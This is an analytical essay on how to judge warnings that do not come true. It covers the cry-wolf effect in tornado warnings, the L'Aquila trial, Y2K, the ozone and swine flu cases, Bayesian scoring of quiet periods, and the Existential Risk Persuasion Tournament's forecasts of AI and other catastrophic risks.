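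In the volcano example, Mowshowitz mostly blames the queen, who asked for warnings but rewarded reassurance. He suspects she mainly wanted to be able to say she had an institute, much as a shop hires a guard to satisfy its insurer. He proposes that someone else judge whether each alarm was justified by the signs at the time, and that the queen reward justified alarms even when no eruption follows. She should also estimate how often alarms ought to occur and be suspicious if there are too few. She could run three departments that don't talk to one another, or have someone dump strange-smelling material near the volcano and see who reports it.

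Counting alarms is a useful way to check whether an adviser is reading the signs. Eruptions are too rare to show this, but honest alarms in the example are fifty times as frequent. By the rule of three, about 60 years without an alarm would be strong evidence that an adviser is not reading the signs. An adviser who knows the queen distrusts silence can defeat this check by raising alarms at random, but his responses to the planted signs would expose him too.

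### What false alarms cost

Institutions have a good reason to dislike false alarms, since people may stop listening. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*, and American tornado warnings are the best-studied case. About three quarters of these warnings are false, a share the National Weather Service tracks as the *false-alarm ratio*. The ratio for Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884 was 72 percent, though he forecast for much larger areas and longer periods.

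The US National Weather Service evaluates its forecasters and offices on their hits, misses and false alarms, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). Since 2012 it has put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that the false-alarm ratio has fallen since then, but that forecasters also warn about a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice. Whether this trade-off saves lives depends on how much harm false alarms do.

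*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Simmons and Sutter, compares tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Holding other factors constant, they estimated that a ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. Longer notice saved lives on about the same scale. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

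Casualties are an indirect measure of whether people took shelter, so Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. The odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower for each additional ten percentage points in the county's false-alarm ratio. But almost two thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the ratio was above 50 percent in most of the areas. These ratings also did not predict what people did. It is hard to see how false alarms could have discouraged people who were unaware of them. The evidence is also limited despite the 804 interviews, because only 11 percent of the sample responded and all the differences in the ratio came from 17 events.

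Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states in 2016. On average, respondents guessed that 39 percent of warnings were false, but the real figure for their counties averaged about 87 percent. Their guesses were unrelated to the real figures, and the real figures did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that the odds of acting where every warning is false are about a seventh of the odds where none is. In Lim and colleagues' two estimates, the odds where every warning is false were 1.8 and 1.3 times the odds where none is, and neither estimate was distinguishable from no effect. Chance alone does not easily explain so wide a gap between the two studies. Lim and colleagues' surveys relied on people's memories of past warnings, and nearly a third of respondents lived in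 counties where every warning had been false, which left less variation to study. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 44 percent said they would be more critical of the next warning, but 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions.

Laboratory experiments can vary the rate of false alarms directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Decisions were worse when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference, but adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance and decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes the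 cry-wolf effect among the 354 participants as significant but moderate. Lim and colleagues nevertheless cite the same experiment as evidence against such an effect, apparently because slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference.

*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* found that drivers alerted to an approaching emergency vehicle moved over more slowly if they had experienced a false alarm than if they had received only true alerts. Two false alarms were no worse than one. If that holds more widely, a service that has already raised some false alarms loses little by raising another.

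The cry-wolf effect is probably real, but the evidence that it is large comes mainly from one set of casualty statistics. That evidence does not justify treating each false alarm as a failure, and it better supports stating probabilities. Ugarov (2023) estimates that probabilistic tornado warnings would reduce both deaths and the total cost of the time people spend sheltering.

### When the reassurer gets the blame

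Rain forecasters have the opposite bias. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20 percent chance of rain, it rained only about 5 percent of the time, and the forecasters knew it. Viewers blame the forecaster when they get wet on a day that was supposed to be dry, but are pleased when predicted rain doesn't come. By the formula for the best misleading report, a forecaster should report 5 percent as 20 percent if the audience gives wet days almost five times the weight of dry ones. The National Weather Service, which depends less on pleasing viewers, was well calibrated.

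The trial after the earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, is the best-known case of punishing reassurance. Prosecutors charged scientists and an official over what they had told the public, though many press reports treated it as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake. Small tremors had shaken the area for months when a government commission on major risks met in the city on 31 March 2009. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told a television interviewer there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. At the meeting, scientists said a major earthquake was unlikely but nobody could rule one out. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

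Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. They argued that the group had assessed the risk superficially and given incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information, which persuaded some of the victims to stay indoors after a tremor instead of going outside, as was the local custom. The court convicted all seven in October 2012 and sentenced them to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that outcome in 2015. The chance of a strong earthquake was roughly 0.1 percent, so it was fair to call one "very unlikely", but nobody could promise that there was "no danger".

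In the days before the earthquake, the same authorities had reported Giampaolo Giuliani to the police for spreading alarm. Giuliani was a technician who tried to predict earthquakes from radon gas. Seismologists had no good evidence that his method worked, so the complaint was understandable. But anybody in L'Aquila could see that a warning might get someone into trouble within days, while a reassurance would do so only if an earthquake followed.

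*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) notes that later assessments judged a 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, in the Caribbean, to have been justified even though the feared eruption did not follow. Failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. All three eruptions were deadly, so the criticism shows how people treat a missed warning after a disaster, but it is little evidence of how they treat a cautious official in the years before one.

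### Which bias wins

An adviser who cares only about his own career can compare two penalties. Call the penalty for a false alarm *F* and the penalty for a missed disaster *M*, and suppose he must raise *k* false alarms for every disaster he catches. On average he does better to keep quiet when

$$kF > M$$

Suppose an adviser is penalized *F* for a false alarm and *M* for a missed disaster, while the public loses *C* from a false alarm and *L* from a missed disaster. If warnings produce *k* false alarms for every disaster they catch, silence is better for the public when *kC* is greater than *L*. The adviser's interests match the public's if *M*/*F* equals *L*/*C*. If *M*/*F* is lower, he will reassure too much, and if it is higher, he will warn too much.

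Ardid and colleagues assumed that a false alarm at Whakaari costs half a million dollars and that one missed eruption in five causes losses of 20 million. A missed eruption then costs 4 million on average, so warnings are worthwhile up to eight false alarms for each eruption caught. That limit supports both of Mowshowitz's judgments about the port. Warnings that are right 2 percent of the time bring 49 false alarms per hurricane, which is far too many, while warnings that are right 20 percent of the time bring four, which is within the limit. More false alarms are acceptable where a miss would kill many more people. Ardid and colleagues also reconstructed the period before the 2014 eruption of Ontake, which killed 63, and estimated that a forecast with 40 false alarms would still have cut losses by about 90 percent if people had acted on every alert.

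To warn of each eruption, the queen's advisers have to raise 49 false alarms, and an adviser loses their job for each one. Except perhaps for prison, no penalty she could impose for missing an eruption is 49 times as bad as dismissal. Few advisers would face that penalty anyway, because 97 percent of thirty-year careers on the island would pass without an eruption.

The rate that matters is therefore the number of disasters per career, not per forecast. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay who had worked as a lifeguard estimated that the chance of seeing somebody drowning at any one glance was about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the volcano's yearly risk. But lifeguards look every 15 to 30 seconds, and he and his colleagues saved a few people each summer, so a lifeguard who relied on the rock would have lost the job before autumn.

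It also matters who pays for a precaution. Closing Whakaari to visitors costs tour operators money immediately, and they can complain to the officials who ordered it, while the people a closure saves don't know that it saved them. Ardid and colleagues list lobbying by tourism operators among the obstacles to acting on forecasts. They also found that toward the end of their record at Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, precautions had cost more than doing nothing, because no eruption had hurt anyone. An official would have found it hard to defend the budget for precautions at that point.

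The bias shifts toward too many warnings when the person who gives them risks almost nothing by doing so. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an authority that receives either a strong or a weak sign of danger and can order people to leave. If the authority loses little by giving an order, it also gives orders on weak signs, and residents learn to disregard them. Giving the authority more to lose from each order can restore compliance, because residents then know that it has seen a strong sign. An author or campaign group that gains attention from each warning and loses nothing when no disaster follows is in much the same position as an authority that loses little by giving orders.

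For a terminal catastrophe, *M*, the penalty for failing to warn, is zero, so the bias depends entirely on how a false alarm affects the person who raises it. A false alarm may end someone's career in an organization that must pay for precautions, but it may benefit someone who sells books about the end of the world.

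## When a quiet year shows that a warning was wrong

An institution that wants to stop punishing people for honest warnings has to know which of the warnings that didn't come true were wrong. After a quiet year, four kinds of warning look much the same, and each needs its own test.

| What the warner claimed | What to ask | Effect of a quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster by a stated date | Has the date passed? | Refutes the claim |
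| A fixed risk every year | How large a risk, over how many years? | Weakens it slowly |
| A danger that grows ("not yet") | How much of the risk did she place before today? | Hardly touches it if most of the risk lies ahead |
| Disaster unless people act | What happened where people did little? | Depends on the answer |

### How much a quiet period counts

Suppose that a warner originally gave a disaster probability *F* of happening by today, and a reassurer gave it probability *G*. It has not happened. The warner had given that result a probability of 1 − *F* and the reassurer 1 − *G*, so by Bayes's theorem a listener should multiply the odds in the warner's favor by

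$$\frac{1-F}{1-G}$$

How much a quiet period counts against the warner depends only on the probability she gave to disaster within that period. Her expectations about later periods do not appear in the formula.

If she said disaster was certain by a date now past, *F* is 1 and the factor 1 − *F* is zero, so no later event can make her prediction right. If she claimed the risk was the same every year, 1 − *F* shrinks slowly, as it did for the dam with a 5 percent chance of bursting. For a danger that grows, *F* can stay very small for decades even if she thinks disaster is likely eventually.

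Suppose two warners both gave a disaster a 20 percent chance of happening by 2100, but one gave it a 1 percent chance of happening before today and the other gave it 10 percent. A listener compares each warner with a reassurer who was certain of safety, starting at even odds. If no disaster has happened, the first warner's odds are multiplied by 0.99, and the listener should now give her a 49.7 percent chance of being right. The second warner's odds are multiplied by 0.90, and her chance falls to 47.4 percent. For the quiet period to favor the reassurer by 20 to 1, a warner must have given disaster a 95 percent chance of happening by now.

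The same figures help to catch a warner who changes her forecast without saying so. Both warners originally gave a 20 percent chance of disaster by 2100. The one who put 1 of those 20 percentage points before today should now say 0.19/0.99, or 19.2 percent, so she can repeat nearly the same warning in good faith. The one who put 10 points before today should now say 0.10/0.90, or 11.1 percent. If she still says 20, she has raised her estimate of the remaining danger and should be able to explain what she has learned.

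### Dangers that grow

Scott Alexander's essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* is mainly about dangers of this sort. In the essay's example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns him that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, but he takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. He decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that if an event will happen eventually, someone who warns that it may happen now has not made a failed prediction when it doesn't.

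Alexander gives no probabilities for the drug, so suppose the doctor began with these.

| Dose | Chance, at the start, that this is the first fatal dose | Chance that it kills him if he survived the smaller ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 5% | 5% |
| 250 mg | 10% | 11% |
| 500 mg | 20% | 24% |
| 1,000 mg | 40% | 62% |

The remaining 25 percent is her estimate of the chance that even 1,000 mg will do no harm. Her own figures gave him a 65 percent chance of surviving the first three doses, so three apparent false alarms were the most likely result. His survival should reassure her somewhat, because her estimate of the chance that a dose of up to 1,000 mg will kill him falls from 75 to 62 percent. But the risk of the next dose has risen from 5 to 62 percent, while the patient thinks it has fallen because he counts only how often she was wrong.

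Some commentators on the war in Ukraine argued that because Russia had not escalated when the United States sent rocket launchers, missiles and F-16 jets, people who feared escalation had been wrong. Alexander, who claims no knowledge of Ukraine, compares a theory that each new weapon carries a 2 percent chance of a Russian nuclear strike with a theory that the chance is zero. The probability of no strike after three weapons is 0.98 cubed, or 0.941, on the first theory and 1 on the second. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should lower the probability of the first only to 48.5 percent.

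That calculation understates his case because it assumes the risk is 2 percent at every step. If the risks of the first three steps had been 0.5, 1 and 2 percent, the theory would still have a 49.1 percent probability after three quiet steps, and it might predict a 4 percent risk for the next.

Alexander admits that he made this mistake himself. In 2024 he dismissed claims that President Biden was in cognitive decline because similar claims in 2020 and 2022 had seemed wrong. He estimates that a man of that age has about a 4 percent chance of developing dementia each year, so after two years without checking, there was an 8 percent chance that he had missed a change. He makes the same argument about critics of a California AI bill, who said that safety advocates had feared each larger size of training run in turn.

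Alexander's counterexample is a pundit called Penny Panic, who announces before every American election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators if they win. When they win, they do neither. Alexander says the doctor's defense does not apply to her, because the chance of dictatorship does not climb toward certainty with each election. A listener should start with some fixed chance per term and change it only on new evidence. Anyone who thinks the chance does rise would have to argue for that separately.

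Suppose a listener thinks the chance of dictatorship is 0.00001 percent a term, Penny says it is 90 percent, and the listener at first considers both estimates equally likely to be right. The listener's combined estimate is then 45 percent. After three terms without a dictatorship, it falls to 0.09 percent, because the chance of three such terms was only one in a thousand if Penny was right. If Penny had said 2 percent, the same three terms would have left her almost as credible as before.

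When a warner is discredited, the listener should return to the estimate she would have made without the warning, not to a lower one. In Alexander's example, a pundit said that Fidel Castro was about to die, and Castro didn't. The sensible estimate of his chance of dying was still whatever the actuarial tables gave for a man of his age.

Warners can also abuse the defense. A doctor who says "don't take more" at every dose will eventually be right, so the death at 1,000 mg shows no skill unless she said beforehand which doses worried her most. Some growing dangers also never arrive. Palladium describes the "coal question", the old idea that coal, then the only source of industrial power, would run out and industrial civilization would end. Every ton burned brought that day closer, until other fuels removed the danger. A warner who says "not yet" should therefore say why the risk is rising,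 roughly when the harm is expected, and what would end the risk.

### Y2K and the countries that did little

Other warners say that the disaster stayed away because people listened. Let *r* be the probability of disaster that the warner gave if nobody acted, and *e* the share of that risk she expected precautions to remove. She then gave a quiet outcome a probability of

$$1 - r(1-e)$$

where people took precautions, and 1 − *r* where they did not. With *r* at 80 percent and *e* at 90 percent, those are 92 percent and 20 percent. Compared with a reassurer who expected no trouble anywhere, quiet counts against her by about 1.1 to 1 in a place that prepared and by 5 to 1 in a place that didn't. The useful evidence comes from people who faced the danger and ignored the warning.

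Programmers had saved storage by writing years with two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900. Many people expected this flaw, the Y2K bug, to cause widespread failures at midnight on 31 December 1999. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, reports that Australia spent A$12 billion on the problem and the world as much as US$500 billion. Almost nothing went wrong. John Koskinen, who had coordinated the American effort, said soon afterward that if repairs had stopped two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end."

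Italy had done much less. Its official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Engineers repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even that work was inadequate. Much of Eastern Europe and the developing world almost entirely ignored the problem. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. The CIA warned of a possible breakdown in Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). By the time midnight approached New York, Europe had passed it without evident trouble.

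Quiggin, an economist, is not a neutral judge, because he published skeptical articles in 1999, but he did commit himself before the outcome was known. He later recalled in *Y2K* that by 1999 skeptics were predicting a non-event even for schools, businesses and countries that had done little to prepare, while the dominant view was that results outside the English-speaking world would be dire.

Defenders of the spending had several replies. An official American report suggested that the unprepared countries were less technically advanced and so less vulnerable. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, and adds that countries still running old mainframes should have suffered most. But the reply is plausible for some systems. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's afraid of Y2K?* cites an accidents analyst who thought Russia's nuclear centers were too old for the bug to pose much risk. Some precautions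 were also cheap. Russia, for example, planned to put its electrical grid under manual control on the last night of the year. In a press report that the Cult Education Institute reposted, computer experts said that many countries had worked harder in the final months than outsiders realized, and that earlier assessments had relied on scarce information.

The best reply is that the unprepared countries benefited from American work. Suppose a forecaster had given each of ten such countries an even chance of serious disruption. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that all ten would escape was about one in a thousand. If they all depended on whether the same suppliers had corrected the same software, the chance was one in two. Quiggin answers that relying on shared suppliers fits badly with the warners' claim that technicians had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks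 why Australia did not copy Italy. His question is a good argument against Australia's spending, but it cannot show what would have happened if the United States had also done nothing.

Computer systems had also faced similar tests in 1999. Many people expected failures on 1 January and 9 September, and many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999. Nobody reported a failure of a critical system, and Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. By the rule of three, however, a clean 1999 was compatible with five or six critical failures in 2000, if Gartner's share was right and failures were independent. People who feared a cascade denied that failures were independent. Still, a clean 1999 was evidence against a general collapse, and officials ignored it.

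The bug was real. Surveys before the date found that more than 70 percent of American companies had already had Y2K glitches, nearly all of them unnoticed by the public. In a *Rankin On Thursday* column from the time, Rankin points out that The Gambia had major problems on the night, and argues that one such case proves the problem existed. It does, but it is little evidence of the problem's scale. Quiggin accepts that a vigorous repair effort made sense for critical systems, but thinks that elsewhere people could have fixed failures as they occurred. The people who predicted breakdown in countries that had done little were wrong. It is harder to settle whether the spending prevented disaster in the United States. Quiggin notes that officials who advocated it ran little risk, because they could always credit a quiet New Year to their program. That defense is only an excuse until someone checks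 it against what happened to those who had not prepared.

### The ozone layer and the swine flu

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. All countries share one ozone layer, so nobody can find out what the agreement prevented by comparing countries that limited CFCs with countries that didn't. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) instead simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs.

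In that world, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053 and then collapses to near zero by 2058. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* also reports that by 2060 the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern midlatitudes in summer. According to the blog review *It's official*, the simulation leaves out how the extra CFCs would warm the sea surface and does not constrain some chemical effects in the lower atmosphere, so the dates are uncertain.

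The claim that the treaty prevented a disaster still has much better support than a bare assertion. Laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere had established that CFCs destroy ozone, and the process that causes the simulated collapse already operates in the Antarctic ozone hole. Some of the predicted harm had happened before the precautions could work. It is also too early to call the tropical collapse a failed prediction, because it would not have come until the 2050s even without the treaty. The treaty's success was not certain in advance either, and Stolarski, a co-author, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected it to work as well as it has.

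The American swine flu campaign of 1976 had no such support. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter by Hansen and Tickner, describes the campaign. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, one fatally, with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain, and two theories about flu cycles pointed to another soon. President Ford said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution" and decided to immunize the whole population.

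The program reached about 40 million of 200 million Americans before officials suspended it over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among people who had received the vaccine. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Four fifths of Americans had not been vaccinated, so the vaccine cannot explain why no epidemic came.

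There was some evidence of this beforehand. When British researchers injected six volunteers with the virus, only four developed symptoms, all minor. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer signal came. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was a mistake, given what officials knew and how many lives were at stake. Anyone who predicted an epidemic was wrong, but it may have been reasonable to say that one was possible.

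### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The swine flu campaign is one of only four cases that Hansen and Tickner accept as false alarms, out of 88 alleged by critics of regulation. They took most of the 88 from a few books and articles attacking environmental and health scares, and checked each against reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then the research literature. They counted a case as a false alarm if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

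Their list of cases divides as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precautions would create other risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms are a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. The real risks include ozone depletion and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, so critics had listed some well-founded warnings as scares.

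Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. Their figures do not support so broad a conclusion, because they counted mistaken regulations and left out mistaken warnings that regulators ignored. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link and ten of the authors withdrew their support, but meanwhile fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. The warning was false and harmful, but Hansen and Tickner place it among the 11 cases in which regulators never acted.

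The 32 undecided cases matter even more. If all of them turned out to be real dangers, only 4 of the 64 real, undecided and false cases would be false alarms, or 6 percent. If all of them turned out to be harmless, 36 would be false alarms, or 56 percent. It takes strong evidence to show that something does no harm, so the standard of proof leaves more cases undecided.

The list is also a poor sample of warnings in general. As Hansen and Tickner point out, American and European regulators face many obstacles before they can act on an uncertain hazard. The warnings they do act on are therefore probably better founded than most. The scarcity of false alarms is still informative about the critics, because a list drawn from their books should have made false alarms easy to find. When the European Environment Agency prepared an earlier volume on ignored warnings, its editors invited industry representatives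 to submit false alarms, and no suitable ones emerged.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputed the "real" verdicts as well. He objected that Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in the original study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had labeled many highly uncertain risks real. He said they had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could be labeled real by such criteria. His criticism is weak for acid rain and second-hand smoke, but it may well apply to some of the other verdicts. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

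### Coffee, novels and television

People who want to dismiss a new warning often cite older ones about quite different things. They argue that earlier generations feared coffee, novels and television, that those fears came to nothing, and that the present fear will too.

Some of the old warnings were more accurate than their reputation suggests. Kings feared that their subjects might plot revolution in coffeehouses, and coffeehouse meetings did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution. People who said that books would weaken the habit of memorizing were also right. These warnings seem mistaken now mostly because later generations did not mind losing what the warners valued. Other warnings were wrong, such as the claim that Dungeons & Dragons would turn its players into satanists.

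Collecting only accurate predictions, or only inaccurate ones, is again selection on the outcome. Suppose we want to know whether 50 percent or 90 percent of warnings about new things prove groundless. If someone picks five old warnings at random and all five prove groundless, the evidence favors the higher figure by about 19 to 1, which is (0.9/0.5)^5. If someone searches for five groundless warnings and finds them, the evidence favors neither figure, because the search would succeed either way. The same applies to a search for dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline.

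Even a random sample of past warnings would be of limited use if it mixed fears of moral decline with fears of mass death. A critic of television and a critic of nuclear weapons rely on different evidence, so one being wrong is very weak evidence that the other is wrong. A listener learns more from earlier warnings that used the same kind of reasoning about the same kind of danger.

People who warn about AI have their own version of the coffee argument. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They cite this story against those who call superintelligent machines impossible. The story shows that confident experts can be wrong about what is possible, but experts were right to dismiss perpetual motion machines.

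## Testing both sides on questions that can be answered

How old warnings about coffee or television turned out is weak evidence about the people now arguing over a new danger. It is better to ask those who predict catastrophe and those who predict safety the same questions, and score both on their answers. Whether the disaster will happen is a poor question, because scoring it would take decades or nobody would be left to do it. Researchers have therefore looked for things they can check sooner, such as events due within a few years or how well forecasters know one another's opinions. At least one pair of opponents has bet money on their disagreement.

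### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt so far was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, named AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the main topics. Participants made their own forecasts, revised them in teams and wrote out their reasons. The organizers rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The questions ranged from events within three years to human extinction by 2100.

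The median estimates below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction from AI included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
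|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups agreed most on nuclear war and least on AI. People who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general, not about any particular technology.

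Four months of argument changed few minds among either the superforecasters or the participants most worried about AI, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less at risk of an embarrassing score. In support, they report that the most worried participants made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That pattern would also fit a sincere belief that the danger lies decades away.

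The experts' median is a weak guide to what experts in general believe. According to comments on the announcement, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it.

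### What the near-term questions showed

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

The two groups made different mistakes, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

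| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Each of the four results favors the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results are independent. They probably aren't, because all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so the fair figure is much closer to the ratio for a single result.

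On climate technology, experts were further off than superforecasters. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove nearly twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and the actual amount was a small fraction of either forecast. In these examples experts expected faster change, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their lead on AI benchmarks therefore doesn't prove that they have better judgment about technology.

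Assuming faster progress also does little to settle the argument about extinction. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent during the tournament. When the survey told them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070, they gave 1 percent. The experts went from 2 percent to 6 percent. Accepting the experts' faster timetable therefore narrows the gap from about ninefold to sixfold, and the rest of the disagreement is about what such systems would do.

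The people with the best short-range scores did not lean clearly toward either side. If they had, that would have been some evidence for the side they favored. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With over a hundred participants, a strong link would probably have shown up, but 38 questions measure accuracy too roughly to rule out a weak one.

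The questions may explain part of this result. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Gilbert's "no tornado" forecast would have done well here for the same reason. When the organizers compared the participants most and least worried about AI, they found surprisingly close agreement on 45 shorter-range indicators. If a warner and a reassurer both say 30 percent, they get the same score whatever happens, and adding more such questions won't separate them.

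### Paying forecasters to predict one another

For questions that resolve after 2030, the organizers used *reciprocal scoring*, a method designed for questions nobody can resolve (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). In the basic version, organizers randomly assign skilled forecasters to two separate teams and pay each team according to how closely it predicts the other's median forecast. If each team expects the other to try to answer accurately, its best prediction of the other's answer is its own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural one for both teams to settle on.

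A forecaster who is paid only if humanity survives does best to put the probability of extinction at zero. Scoring her against an opinion that already exists avoids this problem because she can be paid now. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such scores a "silver standard" and advise trusting them only where they demonstrably help, for example by predicting outcomes that can be checked.

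The evidence that they help is promising but limited. In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts each. People paid for predicting the forecasts of a superforecaster team were about as accurate as people paid for predicting real outcomes, and more accurate than a control group. But Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the superforecasters themselves were scored on real outcomes, so the experiment tested whether ordinary people can predict the forecasts of a well-informed group, not how two groups do when they have only each other's forecasts to predict. In a second study, two teams did predict each other's estimates of how Covid policies affected deaths. Their median estimates were fairly similar, but nobody knows the true effects.

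In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports their estimates of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others best said 0.4 percent, and the worst fifth said 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. A natural reading is that the people who best understood both sides' arguments found the reassuring ones stronger.

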